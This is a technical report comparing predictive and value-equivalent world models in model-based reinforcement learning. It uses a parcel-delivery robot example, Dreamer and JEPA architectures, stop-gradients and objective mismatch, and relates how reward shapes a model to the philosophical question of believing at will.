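# Predictive World Models versus Value-Equivalent Models in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

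## Background: learned models, training signals and believing at will

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that takes actions, learns from a numerical reward which actions to prefer. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, which predicts the results of its actions, and uses those predictions to decide what to do. Designers can train a predictive model, which learns to match whatever the agent observes, or a value-equivalent model, which has to be right only where estimates of future reward depend on it. The choice affects how much reward shapes the agent's representation of the world, so it is related to the old philosophical question of whether people can believe something because believing it would benefit them.

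### An agent that plans inside a model

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to a customer across a canal. The state at any moment is the robot's position plus anything else that affects what happens next, such as whether the drawbridge is up. The robot can seldom observe the state directly, so it compresses its observations, mostly camera images, into a latent state, an internal summary that the model uses to make predictions. At the depot, the robot has two possible actions, taking the bridge or taking the ring road. An on-time delivery earns a reward of 10, and everything else earns 0. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

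What the robot should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. The ring road always gets the parcel there on the fifth step, for a return of $0.9^4 \times 10$, or about 6.56. The bridge gets it there on the second step, for a return of 9, but only if the bridge is down. If it is up, the robot arrives too late and earns nothing.

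The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, \pi]$. Suppose the bridge is lowered on 60% of trips. The policy of always taking the bridge then has a value of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 at the depot, and the ring road is the better choice. The bridge would be better only if it were lowered on more than 72.9% of trips.

The robot does not know that 60% figure at the start. It could try both routes many times and average the results, which is roughly what model-free methods do. A model-based robot instead learns an estimate, $q$, of how often the bridge is down. It can use $q$ to plan, simulating both routes in the model before it sets out and comparing the predicted returns. Or it can use $q$ to generate imagined trips and train its policy on them, so that it acts without looking ahead on the real trip. Murphy calls these decision-time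 planning and background planning.

Practice inside a model can greatly reduce the real experience an agent needs. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reran a maze experiment with Dyna, an architecture Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent makes extra updates on transitions drawn from its model. Over 3,000 real steps, agents with fifty extra updates per step reached the goal 52 times on average, while agents with none reached it 3.5 times. The advantage depends on the model being right, however. After the first 1,000 steps, Rawat moved the only gap in the maze's wall without telling the agents. The fifty-update agents had reached the goal about 42 times by then. They reached it only about ten more times in the remaining 2,000 steps, which they started with a model of the old maze.

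### Losses, gradients and stop-gradients

The policy, the value function and the model are usually neural networks, whose outputs depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss is a number that measures how badly a network does at a task. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. To increase a quantity instead, training moves the parameters along that quantity's gradient.

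A case with two parameters shows the mechanics. Let $a$ be the robot's estimate of the value at the depot when it means to take the bridge, and let $b$ be its estimate one step later, at the foot of the bridge. No reward arrives in between, so (leaving discounting aside) the two estimates should agree, and a natural loss is

$$L = (a - b)^2.$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ the loss is 9. The gradient is $2(a-b) = -6$ for $a$ and $-2(a-b) = +6$ for $b$. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient moves $a$ up to 2.6 and $b$ down to 4.4, and further steps bring the two together at 3.5.

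With a stop-gradient around $b$, the loss becomes $(a - \mathrm{sg}(b))^2$. The stop-gradient leaves the value of $b$ unchanged when the computer evaluates the loss, but its own gradient is zero (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026, *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*). The loss is still 9 and the gradient for $a$ is still −6, but the gradient for $b$ is now 0. After one step, $a$ is 2.6 and $b$ is still 5. Repeated steps bring $a$ to 5. Value learning routinely relies on this asymmetry because the later estimate is closer to the actual reward and usually better informed. Without the stop-gradient, training would also move the better estimate toward the worse one.

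A stop-gradient closes one path to a parameter. It does not freeze the parameter. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, give an example in which the training step increases the function

$$f = w_1 \cdot \mathrm{sg}(w_2) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

When $\epsilon = 0.1$ and both parameters are 1, the gradient without the stop-gradient is 0.9 for each parameter, and both grow. With the stop-gradient, the gradient for $w_1$ is still 0.9, but the gradient for $w_2$ becomes −0.1. $w_2$ now decreases because it also appears in the second term, where its gradient is not blocked. Keeping a signal away from a set of parameters therefore requires blocking every path by which it could reach them.

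Shen and colleagues point out that the update resulting from the operation may also not be the gradient of any function, so training can in principle circle indefinitely without converging. Their findings for value learning are mostly reassuring. In the idealised case of a network that can represent any function, the updates come to rest only at the correct value function. Balduzzi and colleagues are more wary. When they simulated their example with a little noise added, cutting the learning rate of $w_2$ to an eighth was enough to make a well-behaved system unstable.

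### Two ways to train the model

A predictive model learns from observed outcomes, and its standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the robot's model gives a 0.6 chance that the bridge is lowered, the loss is about 0.51 when the bridge is down and about 0.92 when it is up. Over many trips, the average loss is lowest when the estimate matches the true frequency. With camera images, the model encodes each image into a latent state, predicts the next latent state, and often decodes that prediction into an image to compare with the real one. The loss covers the whole picture, including the colour of the boats as well as the position of the bridge. Such models usually also include a reward predictor, since the agent cannot plan without one.

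A value-equivalent model has to meet a narrower standard than a predictive one. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if both give the same result whenever the agent adds expected immediate reward to discounted future value. Training therefore penalises only errors that change this sum. Suppose the bridge is sometimes up for a barge and sometimes up for repairs, and the robot earns nothing on that trip either way. A model that confuses barges with repair crews gives the same values as the real canal, so training doesn't penalise the mistake. MuZero, a system for board games and Atari games, similarly trains its model to predict rewards, values and the choices its search recommends, not to reproduce the screen.

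Many systems mix the predictive and value-equivalent approaches. Murphy sorts world models by what their losses train them to predict (observations, latent states, rewards, values or policies), and several combine three of these targets. In an extreme case, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick which of two computer programs will score higher when run, without predicting anything about the run itself.

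### Two signals that share a name

People speak loosely of a "reward gradient" reaching the world model, and the phrase covers two quite different things.

The reward-accuracy gradient moves a prediction of reward or value toward a target. Let $\omega$ stand for whichever parameters receive the signal, $\hat{y}$ for the prediction and $y$ for the target, which may be an observed reward or a better estimate held still by a stop-gradient. For a squared-error loss the update direction is

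$$-\nabla_\omega \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2 = (y - \hat{y})\,\nabla_\omega \hat{y}.$$

The return gradient changes parameters so that predicted return rises. With $\hat{J}$ for the predicted return, the update direction is

$$\nabla_\omega \hat{J}.$$

When the prediction is itself the predicted return, the formulas differ by a single factor, the error $(y - \hat{y})$. Information from the outside world enters only through this factor, which shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the target and changes sign if the prediction overshoots. The return gradient contains neither the error nor a target.

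In the robot's case, the predicted return from taking the bridge is $9q$ and the true average is 5.4. At $q = 0.5$ the prediction is 4.5, which is too low. The reward-accuracy gradient on $q$ averages 0.9 × 9 = +8.1 and the return gradient is +9, so both raise $q$ and their direction alone doesn't distinguish them. At $q = 0.7$ the prediction is 6.3, which is too high. The reward-accuracy gradient is now −8.1, but the return gradient is still +9 and, if used alone, would raise $q$ to 1. Once $q$ passed 0.729, the robot would switch to the bridge, expecting up to 9 but getting 5.4 on average, less than the 6.56 it would have got from the ring road. The model would then be optimistic, meaning that it would give a favourable outcome more than its true probability.

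The return gradient is harmless and necessary in the policy, whose job is to achieve high return. Dreamer, the agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), uses both signals. It trains its policy to increase the estimated value of imagined trajectories, and its value network to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and those estimates, with a stop-gradient around the targets. The return gradient has to pass back through the world model to reach the policy, because the policy's actions affect imagined reward only through the model's predictions. But Hafner and colleagues hold the model's parameters fixed during this phase, so the gradient doesn't change them. A stop-gradient on the model's predictions would also have protected the model, but it would have blocked this gradient from reaching the policy.

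The mathematics does not require that restraint. Predicted return depends on both the model's parameters and the policy's, and it would rise faster if the designer let the return gradient update both. In this report, gradient isolation means training the world model so that a named reward signal cannot change its parameters, whether by stop-gradients, separate losses or frozen weights. The signal must be named because a model can be isolated from one reward signal but not another. A value-equivalent model needs reward-accuracy gradients, but its definition gives no role to a return gradient. A predictive model needs neither, although in practice gradients from its reward predictor's loss often reach the latent state too.

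### Believing at will

Doxastic involuntarism is the view that people cannot form a belief simply by deciding to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) contrasts belief with imagination: most people can picture a pine tree at will, but involuntarists deny that anyone can form a belief in the same way. In a well-known example from 1988, the philosopher William Alston asked readers to suppose that someone offers them $500,000,000 to believe that the United States is still a British colony. A reader who badly wants the money may still be unable to form the belief. Involuntarists can grant that people influence their beliefs indirectly, by choosing what to read or whom to spend time with, and that people can act as if something were true. Some, like Alston, base the view on human psychology, while others, following Bernard Williams, think the concept of belief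 itself rules out believing at will.

The robot faces a version of the same offer. Training $q$ on the return gradient would immediately raise the predicted return by raising $q$, without changing how often the bridge is down. Under gradient isolation, the prospect of reward can still change which route the robot takes, but it cannot directly change the estimate. If the involuntarists are right, something similar prevents people from turning a wish directly into a belief, which raises the question of whether a training rule could do the same in a machine.

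## The case for training the model on prediction alone

The simplest way to keep reward from changing a world model is to train the model without reward. Safety researchers have their own reasons for wanting this, but the engineers who build predictive models mostly argue that it makes good use of data. The agent receives observations at every step, whether or not it is doing well, and what the model learns from them stays useful when the task changes. Training can also begin before anyone has defined a task.

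### More to learn from, and sooner

An agent can receive far more data from its observations than from its rewards. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes training the DreamerV3 agent to find diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a world made of blocks. At each step the agent receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, so a full one contains more than 440 million pixel values. In the same episode the agent can earn a reward of 1 at most twelve times, once for each new item on the way to a diamond. The only other rewards are tiny adjustments for health.

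In *World Models*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026) makes a similar calculation for children. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and two million optic nerve fibres have each carried roughly a byte per second. That comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the text used to train a large language model. Byte counts overstate the amount of useful information, since successive frames are nearly identical and much of what differs between them is irrelevant to any task. But even if only one pixel value in a million were useful to the Minecraft agent, a full episode would still supply more than 400 useful values.

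The model's independence from reward is useful when the task changes. In the canal example, a value-equivalent model could treat barges and repair crews alike, because both prevent the robot from making its delivery. Suppose the company now rewards the robot for bringing lunch to the repair crews. The value-equivalent model has to learn the difference from scratch, while a predictive model that already distinguishes them needs only a new reward predictor. LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training.

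A predictive model can also learn from recordings that contain no rewards, and even from recordings that leave out the actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4's world model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only part of it. They measured how well the model predicted the effects of actions, on a scale from 0% for a model trained with no actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 100 hours of actions, the model reached 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another. With 10 hours, it reached 53% and 75%.

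In a further test, Hafner and colleagues supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. The model had only video of the game's other two dimensions, which look quite different, and its predictions there still reached 76% and 80%. These results come from a single game, but they suggest that a model can learn most of how a world works from video alone, and can learn the effects of its own actions from a much smaller sample.

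### Dreamer's world model, one step at a time

DreamerV3 consists of a world model, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, divide the world model into six parts:

| Part | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | the previous step's $h_{t-1}$, $z_{t-1}$ and action $a_{t-1}$ | a memory, $h_t$ |
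| Encoder | the memory and the current image, $x_t$ | a code for what is new, $z_t$ |
| Dynamics predictor | the memory alone | a guess at that code, $\hat z_t$ |
| Reward predictor | the memory and the code | a predicted reward, $\hat r_t$ |
| Continue predictor | the memory and the code | a prediction of whether the episode continues, $\hat c_t$ |
| Decoder | the memory and the code | a redrawn image, $\hat x_t$ |

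The subscript $t$ counts steps. Every part except the sequence model gives a probability distribution, from which the model draws a value at random.

For the delivery robot at the foot of the bridge, the sequence model updates a running memory, $h_t$, which might record that the bridge began to rise two steps ago. The encoder combines this memory with the current camera image to produce $z_t$, which adds whatever is new in the image. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent state, $s_t$. The dynamics predictor gives a probability for each value that $z_t$ might take, using the memory but not the image. The decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, the reward predictor (or reward head) estimates the reward, and the continue predictor gives the probability that the episode continues.

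During imagination there is no camera image to encode, so the dynamics predictor's output replaces the encoder's. Imagination also leaves out the decoder, which serves to train the latent state, and so takes little compute. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) reported in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* that DreamerV2, the previous version, could run 2,500 imagined sequences in parallel on a single graphics processor.

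### The loss, term by term

DreamerV3 trains all six parts together, on sequences replayed from stored experience. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\right)\right]$$

Let $q_t$ be the probabilities that the encoder gives to the possible values of $z_t$, and $p_t$ the probabilities that the dynamics predictor gives to them. The three terms are then

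$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln \Pr(x_t \mid s_t) - \ln \Pr(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln \Pr(c_t \mid s_t)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{sg}(q_t) \,\|\, p_t\right]\right)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\left(1,\ \mathrm{KL}\left[q_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\right]\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, penalises the model for giving a low probability to the image, reward or continuation that actually occurred. Its image term trains the latent state to keep enough detail to reconstruct the image. Its reward term trains the reward head, which outputs probabilities over a range of possible rewards, so the size of the gradient does not depend on the size of the reward. The head's output weights start at zero because Hafner and colleagues found that a randomly initialised head can predict large rewards that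 do not exist, which delays learning.

The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the encoder's output with the dynamics predictor's. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. Suppose the dynamics predictor gives a 0.6 chance that the bridge is down, and the camera then shows with certainty that it is up. The divergence is $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92. Training could reduce it by improving the prediction, or by changing the encoder so that the latent state no longer records whether the bridge is up. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder would produce the same output for every image, which would be perfectly predictable and useless.

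Stop-gradients let the designer control how much training relies on each remedy. In the dynamics loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$, the stop-gradient is applied to the encoder's output, so the loss trains the predictor and the memory it uses to match the encoder. In the representation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, it is applied to the predictor's output, so the loss trains the encoder to produce latent states that are easier to predict. Some simplification is useful because complex scenes contain details that the agent does not need. The two losses have weights of 1 and 0.1 respectively, so training mostly adjusts the predictor. DreamerV2 split a single divergence in the same way, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Hafner and colleagues explained that they wanted to avoid pulling the latent states toward a predictor that was still poorly trained.

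The $\max(1, \cdot)$ also guards against collapse, a technique known as free bits. Once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), both losses become constant and training concentrates on the prediction loss. If nothing else in the scene were uncertain, the bridge's 0.92 nats would fall below that threshold, and these two losses would not change the estimate of 0.6. In practice, uncertainty about the boats, the people and the weather counts toward the same threshold.

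These stop-gradients control which part of the world model changes when two of its outputs disagree. None of them isolates the model from reward, and the loss would need them even if the environment had no rewards.

### Training the actor and critic in imagination

Behaviour learning starts from latent states that the encoder computed from replayed real experience. From each state, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps. Without moving, the robot might simulate leaving the depot, finding the bridge down and delivering the parcel.

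The critic learns to predict the return from each imagined state. Fifteen steps may be too few to include the reward, so its training target mixes predicted rewards with the critic's own estimates for later states. In DreamerV2's notation, the target is

$$V_t^\lambda = \hat r_t + \hat\gamma_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v(\hat z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^\lambda\right)$$

where $v$ is the critic, $\hat\gamma_t$ is a predicted discount that falls toward zero when the episode is likely to end, and $\lambda$, set to 0.95, gives most of the weight to the longer sums of predicted rewards. At the last imagined step, the target is simply the critic's estimate.

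The actor's training has changed more between versions. In the original Dreamer, the return gradient passes back through the world model to reach the actor. DreamerV2 kept that method for robot control, but for Atari games it used Reinforce, an older method that Hafner and colleagues found worked substantially better there. DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for everything. Apart from a term that encourages exploration, its actor loss is

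$$-\sum_{t}\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t^\lambda - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\right)\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R_t^\lambda$ is the imagined return, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate, $S$ rescales large returns, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the actor gave to the action it took in latent state $s_t$. If the return was better than the critic estimated, training makes the action more likely, and if it was worse, less likely. The stop-gradient turns the return into a plain number, so in DreamerV3 the return gradient no longer passes through the model's predictions at all.

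### What reward can still change

Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV2's world model as separately trained, which is accurate with respect to the policy. They hold the model fixed during behaviour learning, so gradients from the actor and critic do not affect its representations.

Reward also affects the latent state through the world model's loss, which includes a reward-prediction term and which training minimises jointly over all the model's parameters. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward head predicts $\hat r$ by multiplying one number in the latent state, $z$, by a weight $w$. With a squared-error loss, the gradient that reaches $z$ is proportional to $(\hat r - r)\,w$, and it continues into the encoder. It is a reward-accuracy gradient because it contains the prediction error. If the position of the bridge helps to predict reward and the colour of the boats does not, this gradient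 pushes the latent state to record the bridge more clearly.

Keeping a head's gradients from reaching the latent state would be easy. An adapted copy of DreamerV2's code on Hugging Face lists the heads whose gradients may reach it. For any other head, a single line applies a stop-gradient to the latent state before the head receives it. The head still learns to predict its target, but only from information that other losses have trained the latent state to hold.

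DreamerV3 adds a second possible route. Its critic trains on imagined sequences and also, with a lower weight of 0.3, on replayed real ones, which helps in environments where rewards are hard to predict. The equations leave it unclear whether this replay loss changes the latent states as well. Hafner and colleagues write the critic's loss as a function of the critic's parameters alone, which suggests that it does not. But when they tested which signals the agent depends on, one of their experiments stopped the gradients of both reward prediction and value prediction from shaping the representations. The experiment would make little sense unless value gradients normally do so. (The agent turned out to depend mainly on reconstructing images.)

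The available code supports that reading. According to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to a reimplementation of the agent, the code that Dreamer's authors maintain also fits the critic on replayed sequences. In PyTorch's version, the latent states can stay connected to the critic's loss on these sequences, which then trains the recurrent model that produces the states. PyTorch's world-model loss cuts this connection by default, and users have to change a setting to restore it. With the default setting, the world model would therefore be more isolated from the critic's loss than the one Hafner and colleagues appear to have tested.

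The replay loss also supplies a reward-accuracy gradient, although its targets are not purely observed, because they combine recorded rewards with imagined returns. Standard Dreamer is therefore only partly isolated. The return gradient updates the actor but not the world model, but reward-accuracy gradients from the reward head, and apparently also from the critic in DreamerV3, help shape the latent state.

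### Dreamer 4: reward arrives late

Dreamer 4 learns to predict video before reward is introduced. Hafner and colleagues train it in three phases, entirely on recordings of people playing Minecraft. In the first phase, which uses no reward, a network called the tokenizer learns to compress video frames by reconstructing images in which up to 90% of the patches are hidden. Its parameters are then frozen, and a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and from actions when they are available.

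Murphy describes the Dreamer 4 world model as trained on reward-free video, and compares the recipe to that of language models, which also learn from a large body of data before reinforcement learning begins. This description fits only the first phase of training. In the second, Hafner and colleagues add inputs called agent tokens, which specify the current task, and attach two heads to the resulting outputs. One head predicts the recorded rewards and the other imitates the recorded players' actions. The losses for both heads update the transformer, and the video-prediction loss continues so that the model keeps its existing abilities.

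In this phase, the agent tokens can attend to everything else in the transformer, but nothing else can attend to them. This prevents the task from directly influencing the predicted video, which should depend on what the player does and not on what the player is trying to achieve. But the restriction applies only to the forward pass, so it doesn't fully isolate video prediction from the task. During training, gradients from the reward head flow back through the agent tokens into parameters that the transformer also uses to predict video.

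The choice of training data could bias the model too. Half of the recordings in the second phase show players completing one of the tasks, so a model trained to predict video from them could predict success more often than it really happens. Hafner and colleagues therefore apply the video-prediction loss only to the other half, which they sample uniformly, "to avoid optimistic generations".

The return gradient is used only in the third phase, when the agent practises in imagination. The whole transformer is then frozen, and training updates only the policy and value heads. The choice to freeze it seems to be motivated more by saving compute than by principle. In a footnote, Hafner and colleagues report that training the full transformer in this phase gives small additional benefits but takes more compute. It also requires continued use of the losses for video prediction, reward prediction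 and imitation, to preserve those functions. The return gradient would then change parameters that the world model uses, while the other losses would limit how far those functions degrade.

The finished agent was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. More direct evidence for prediction comes from a comparison made before the third phase. Hafner and colleagues trained one policy to imitate players starting from the Dreamer 4 world model, and another starting from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text trained with much more data and computation. The policy built on the world model did better. They take this as a sign that predicting video produces an understanding that is also useful for making decisions. However, the world model had the advantage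 of pretraining on Minecraft itself and had also trained on rewards by then, so the result can't be attributed to prediction alone.

### Predicting without pixels

LeCun agrees that a world model should learn by predicting observations, but rejects the decoder. He left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He thinks a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator, because much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant. For example, if a boat may turn left or right at a junction, a network trained on squared pixel error minimizes that error by drawing a faint boat in both places.

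LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes the current observation and the next one, and predicts the second encoding from the first. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\left\|P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $P$ the predictor. Since nothing has to redraw the image, the encoder can leave out the ripples on the water. For the same reason, collapse is a more serious danger than in Dreamer. An encoder with a constant output would bring this loss to zero, and there is no image term to penalise it.

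LeCun lists two families of remedies. In distillation, which the image model I-JEPA and the video model V-JEPA use, a second copy of the encoder produces the targets. A stop-gradient prevents the loss from updating this copy directly, and its parameters slowly follow those of the encoder being trained. The other family adds a loss term that keeps the encodings informative. For example, SIGReg, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, projects the encodings onto many directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve along each one. This penalises a constant encoding, so SIGReg does not need a stop-gradient.

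LeCun claims that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data. Dreamer 4 is evidence against this. When a person played Minecraft inside its world model, with the model generating every frame, the player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model in the comparison. But the model's memory extended back only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Minecraft is also less noisy than real street footage. The two approaches are closer than LeCun's claim suggests, because Dreamer 4 also predicts in a compressed latent space. They differ in whether that space has to retain enough information to reconstruct the image.

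The purest JEPA systems train the model without reward. DINO-WM, which LeCun presents as an example, encodes a picture of the goal, then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted final encoding comes closest to the picture's encoding. The delivery robot would get a photograph of a parcel on the customer's doorstep, and a new task would require only a new photograph. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of unlabelled video and a million images. One version of it also takes actions into account and plans for robots. LeWorldModel, from 2026, is a JEPA world model trained with SIGReg.

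LeCun also recommends replacing most reinforcement learning with planning of this kind. Reinforcement learning would remain for adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. A failed prediction, rather than a low reward, would then trigger changes to the model. In related work described in NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues developed a way for a world model to respond to mismatches during planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

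JEPA systems have typically trained the encoder and the predictor before adding a way to choose actions. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) instead trains one model to predict the next latent state and generate actions at the same time, with a constraint like SIGReg's on the latent state. Compared with earlier JEPAs, the success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. These gains come from the whole system, so they do not show how much the joint training contributed. The action objective contains no reward, but it lets behaviour shape the latent state, which ends up representing what matters for control as well as what helps to predict the next observation.

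## The case for a model accurate only where decisions depend on it

Designers who train a model on prediction alone assume that better predictions lead to better decisions. That is true of a perfect model, but it can fail for the imperfect ones that agents learn. A prediction loss penalizes every prediction error, including those that do not reduce reward, and it may barely penalize an error that ruins a plan. The alternative is to train the model to be accurate where the agent's choices depend on it and to accept errors everywhere else.

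### Better predictions without better control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Usually, one procedure trains the model to give high probability to recorded transitions, and a separate one picks the actions that earn the most reward according to the model. Objective mismatch is the difference between those two goals. This approach comes from system identification, a part of control engineering that collects data on everything a machine can do and then fits one model for any task. A reinforcement-learning agent has far less data, and most of it comes from the states it visited while attempting a single task.

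Lambert and colleagues tested how much the mismatch matters on two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and in half cheetah, a two-legged robot learns to run. They collected 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah, all trained with PETS, an algorithm that plans with neural networks that make probabilistic predictions. For each model they measured the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to recorded transitions, and the reward that a planner earned with it, averaged over ten trials. They then calculated the correlation between the two for each of three kinds of recorded data. If likelihood reliably predicted reward, the correlations would be close to 1.

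| Recordings used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The learning agent's own trajectories | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points from across the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even at the highest of these correlations, 0.59, likelihood accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. The bottom row is unsurprising, because the models had seen little data from most of the state space and a competent planner seldom goes there, so errors there have little effect on its reward. One could keep prediction as the goal but measure it only where it matters to the planner. The 0.07 for half cheetah is also hard to interpret, because the rewards fall into two clusters. Lambert and colleagues trace the split to a failure early in some trials from which the robot can't recover.

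Their other experiment is harder to explain away. Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that produced a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower the reward, while heavily penalizing any loss of likelihood. They changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same as before except at one moment, when a small error in the model led to a very different action. The experiment shows that a model with a high likelihood can still lead to poor control, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the search was designed to find one.

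As a remedy, they also tried giving each transition more weight the closer it lay to an expert's trajectory. With small datasets, this helped the agent learn cartpole from less data. But it requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance, which would make learning one unnecessary. Performance also declined when the training data lay too close to the expert's path, because the data then included little about what happens after a small deviation.

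### What a good likelihood guarantees

The usual defence of likelihood is a result called the simulation lemma. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent version:

$$|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}}+2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right)$$

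The left side is the difference between a policy $\pi$'s expected return in the model and in the real environment. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ bounds the model's average KL divergence from the real environment on the kind of data it was trained on, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds how far $\pi$ departs from the policy that collected the data. If both are zero, the model predicts the expected return exactly.

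However, the guarantee weakens quickly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fraction in front is about 127 times $R_{\max}$. If the model's average divergence is only 0.01 nats and the policy hasn't changed, the lemma limits the error to 12.7 times $R_{\max}$. When rewards are never negative, no return can exceed 10 times $R_{\max}$, so this limit is useless. To guarantee an error of at most one $R_{\max}$, the divergence would have to be below about 0.00006 nats.

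Wei and colleagues point out two further difficulties. In a complex environment, the model's error may never reach zero, even with unlimited data, because the network is too small or has the wrong form. The lemma also favours policies close to the old one, although the agent usually tries to improve on the old one as fast as it can. They acknowledge, however, that in Bayesian theory learning from single transitions is optimal if the agent also tracks its uncertainty about every parameter of the model, though doing so is generally intractable.

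Their review covers 46 papers that propose solutions, and value equivalence is the most common approach. Another approach, differentiable planning, makes the whole planner part of one trainable program, so a single objective can train both the policy and the model. If that objective is the return, its gradient reaches the model, which value equivalence does not require.

### When irrelevant detail uses up the model

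The strongest argument for value equivalence is that a network with a limited number of parameters can't represent everything, and a likelihood loss doesn't prioritize the information that matters for reward. Lee and colleagues prove that in some cases this makes the agent choose wrongly every time.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two computer programs, each of which produces a log of ten bits when run. One bit records whether the program succeeded, and only success earns reward. The other nine are progress messages that don't affect the outcome. The first program succeeds with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Each progress bit is a 1 with probability 0.2 for the first program and 0.8 for the second. The agent's model has only one number per program, $\theta$, which it must use as the probability of a 1 for all ten bits.

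Let $q$ be a program's success rate, $m$ the rate for its progress bits and $d$ the number of progress bits. The expected log-likelihood of the log is

$$(q+dm)\ln\theta + (1+d-q-dm)\ln(1-\theta)$$

which is highest at

$$\hat\theta=\frac{q+dm}{1+d}.$$

For the first program this gives (0.6 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.24, and for the second (0.4 + 9 × 0.8)/10 = 0.76. A planner that uses these numbers as chances of success will always run the second program and succeed 40% of the time, although the first would succeed 60% of the time. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the true averages. Fitting the same model to the success bit alone gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the planner correctly chooses the first program.

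The mistake occurs whenever $d(m_2-m_1)$ is greater than $q_1-q_2$. With these rates, one progress bit is enough to cause it, since the estimates are then 0.4 and 0.6. In Lee and colleagues' example, the better program succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 30%, but with ten progress bits the fit still gives the worse one the higher estimate, 0.85 against 0.16.

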